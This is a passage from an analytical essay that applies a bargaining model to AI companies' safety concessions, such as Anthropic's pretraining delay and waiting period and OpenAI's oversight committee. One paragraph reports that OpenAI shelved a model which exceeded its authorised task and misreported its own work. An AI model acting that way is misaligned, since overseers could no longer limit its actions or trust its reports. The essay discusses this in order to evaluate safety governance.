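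To implement s = 0.21, the company could improve the security of its weights, adopt the waiting period and give up a quarter of the disputed computing power. Together, these measures would use 9 of the 9.4 points. In practice, some measures remove far more risk per point than others, and the company should take those first. For example, if removing a share s of the avoidable risk took 44s² points instead of 44s, the formula would give s = 0.28, which would take only about 3.6 points.

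Two delegates may also be too few for the model. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) discusses AI development from commercial, national and human perspectives. Someone who wants their country to stay ahead might oppose a slowdown even if investors didn't mind it, and neither delegate represents that view.

### Measuring a concession by its effect

Once the company has promised a safety share, somebody has to check whether it delivers. The obvious measures, such as money spent or weeks of delay, can be badly misleading.

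A decision by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a good example, although it didn't come out of a moral parliament. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that he could extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

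Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Eli Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the group thinks this figure is slightly too low.

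Suppose the developer could achieve a delay of at most one year, and that safety rose in proportion to the delay. Six weeks would then give a safety share of about 0.12, and two and a half days would give less than 0.01. A company that measured its concession in calendar time would overstate it by a factor of about 17.

Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland reports that continuing this until AI had taken over most research would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures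 Project's model, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The wait is shorter than the pretraining delay but has a larger effect because it applies again to every new model, though researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, in the meantime.

Days of delay are a proxy for the chance of a catastrophe, which is what the non-endangerment delegate cares about. The estimate of 2 to 3 days leaves out whatever Anthropic achieves with the six weeks. If better security halved the chance that someone steals the weights and causes a disaster with them, that would make a catastrophe less likely even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date. The leaders should therefore estimate the risk of catastrophe with and without the measure, and divide the difference by the total reduction they could have achieved.

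People disagree about how much safety was attainable. Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. Lifland and his colleagues would pause research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the race to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and thinks the car has to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the 14-day wait as hopelessly inadequate. If stopping is an option, almost any other concession achieves only a small share of the attainable safety. Some of this disagreement is therefore about the maximum against which concessions should be measured.

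The comparison also has to be with what the company would otherwise have done. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't easily settle this, but a company's leaders could. If they thought there was a 50% chance that the run would have started in January regardless, they should count half of the effect. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) similarly says that Anthropic's record includes sacrifices it made freely and others that circumstances forced on it.

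OpenAI's decision to shelve a model called GPT-6.1 Astra raises the same question. In September 2026 the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorised task and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI had planned to offer it in ChatGPT and its coding tool within weeks, so shelving it presumably lost the company revenue. But customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so a commercial delegate might have shelved it too. If so, both delegates agree and the decision adds nothing to s.

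### Rules that put safety first

The public reasons for shelving the model sound more like a threshold than a bargain. OpenAI's governing documents go further and bar directors from considering anything but the mission on safety and security issues. The memorandum with the California Attorney General gives a committee of the controlling nonprofit an effective right of approval over the company's actions on these issues. The committee can halt a release even when the risk is below the company's own thresholds, so it can object where a threshold delegate would have no safety reason to.

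Under a rule that gives safety absolute priority, the leaders don't need a credence, a disagreement point or any estimate of a and b. They still have to sort decisions into safety and secondary ones, and the sorting matters much more than in the bargain. If an item worth 10 points to the commercial delegate moves from the secondary side to the safety side, that delegate's total concession rises by 1.6 points in the bargain, but the delegate could lose all 10 under the rule. Commercial staff therefore have a stronger reason to define safety narrowly under the rule, and outsiders can't easily check whether they have. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue.

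However, the developer's mission covers more than safety, as Anthropic's does. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists solving the technical problems of AI safety as one of five goals, alongside prosperity and the wide sharing of AI's benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit", but also argued that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits. A company can give safety great weight and still accept some trades.

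A rule also needs people to enforce it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, that its requests for information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. This is some evidence that the committee's power is real. However, its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff to oversee the company. The critical review *OpenAI Report Card* adds that only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors don't also sit on the company's board. The second of those two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026.

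For a company that has publicly promised to put safety first, the rule is a better choice than bargaining, because the promise shouldn't weaken whenever the company's directors become less sure of the philosophy behind it. Bargaining suits the decisions that the promise leaves open. It also requires more honesty from the leaders, since they choose every input themselves.

### Mistakes and which way they push

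Some mistakes raise the calculated safety share while lowering the protection that the public gets, so it helps to keep the two apart.

| Mistake | Calculated safety share | Actual protection |
|---|---|---|
| Padding the list with sham secondary issues | Too high | Too high for the stated credences |
| Listing risky decisions as secondary | Too high | Too low |
| Counting measures the company would have taken anyway | Too high | Too low |
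| Adjusting credences to fit the answer | Either way | Same direction |
| Letting one side choose the disagreement point | Favours that side | Same direction |

Padding the list with invented disagreements helps the non-endangerment delegate, because it is compensated for giving up claims it doesn't really have. Adding 20 points of them would raise s from 0.21 to 0.23 on the corrected list and from 0.40 to 0.48 on the first list. The commercial delegate has good reason to look for such items and should be allowed to challenge them.

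Counting measures that the company would have taken anyway does more damage. Suppose existing plans already remove 15% of the avoidable risk, and the company counts them towards its 21%. New measures then need to remove only 6 of the remaining 85 percentage points, so the non-endangerment delegate gets about 7% of what was in dispute. The company can avoid this by writing down its existing plans before the bargaining starts and leaving them out of both the concession and the total.

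Adjusted credences are harder to detect because nobody can look up the right figure. When the credence is near 20%, each extra percentage point raises s by about 1.1 points on the corrected list and about 3 on the first. Leaders who wanted a safety share of 0.30 could get it on the corrected list by deciding that their credence had always been 27%. They should record their credences before anyone calculates s, and justify any later change with a moral argument that would have persuaded them regardless of its effect on the launch date.

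Setting the disagreement point gives one side the most power for the least effort. Whoever writes the company's default can move s to 0 or 1 without misstating any cost or credence. The leaders should fix this point for all their decisions before either side knows which default would help it.
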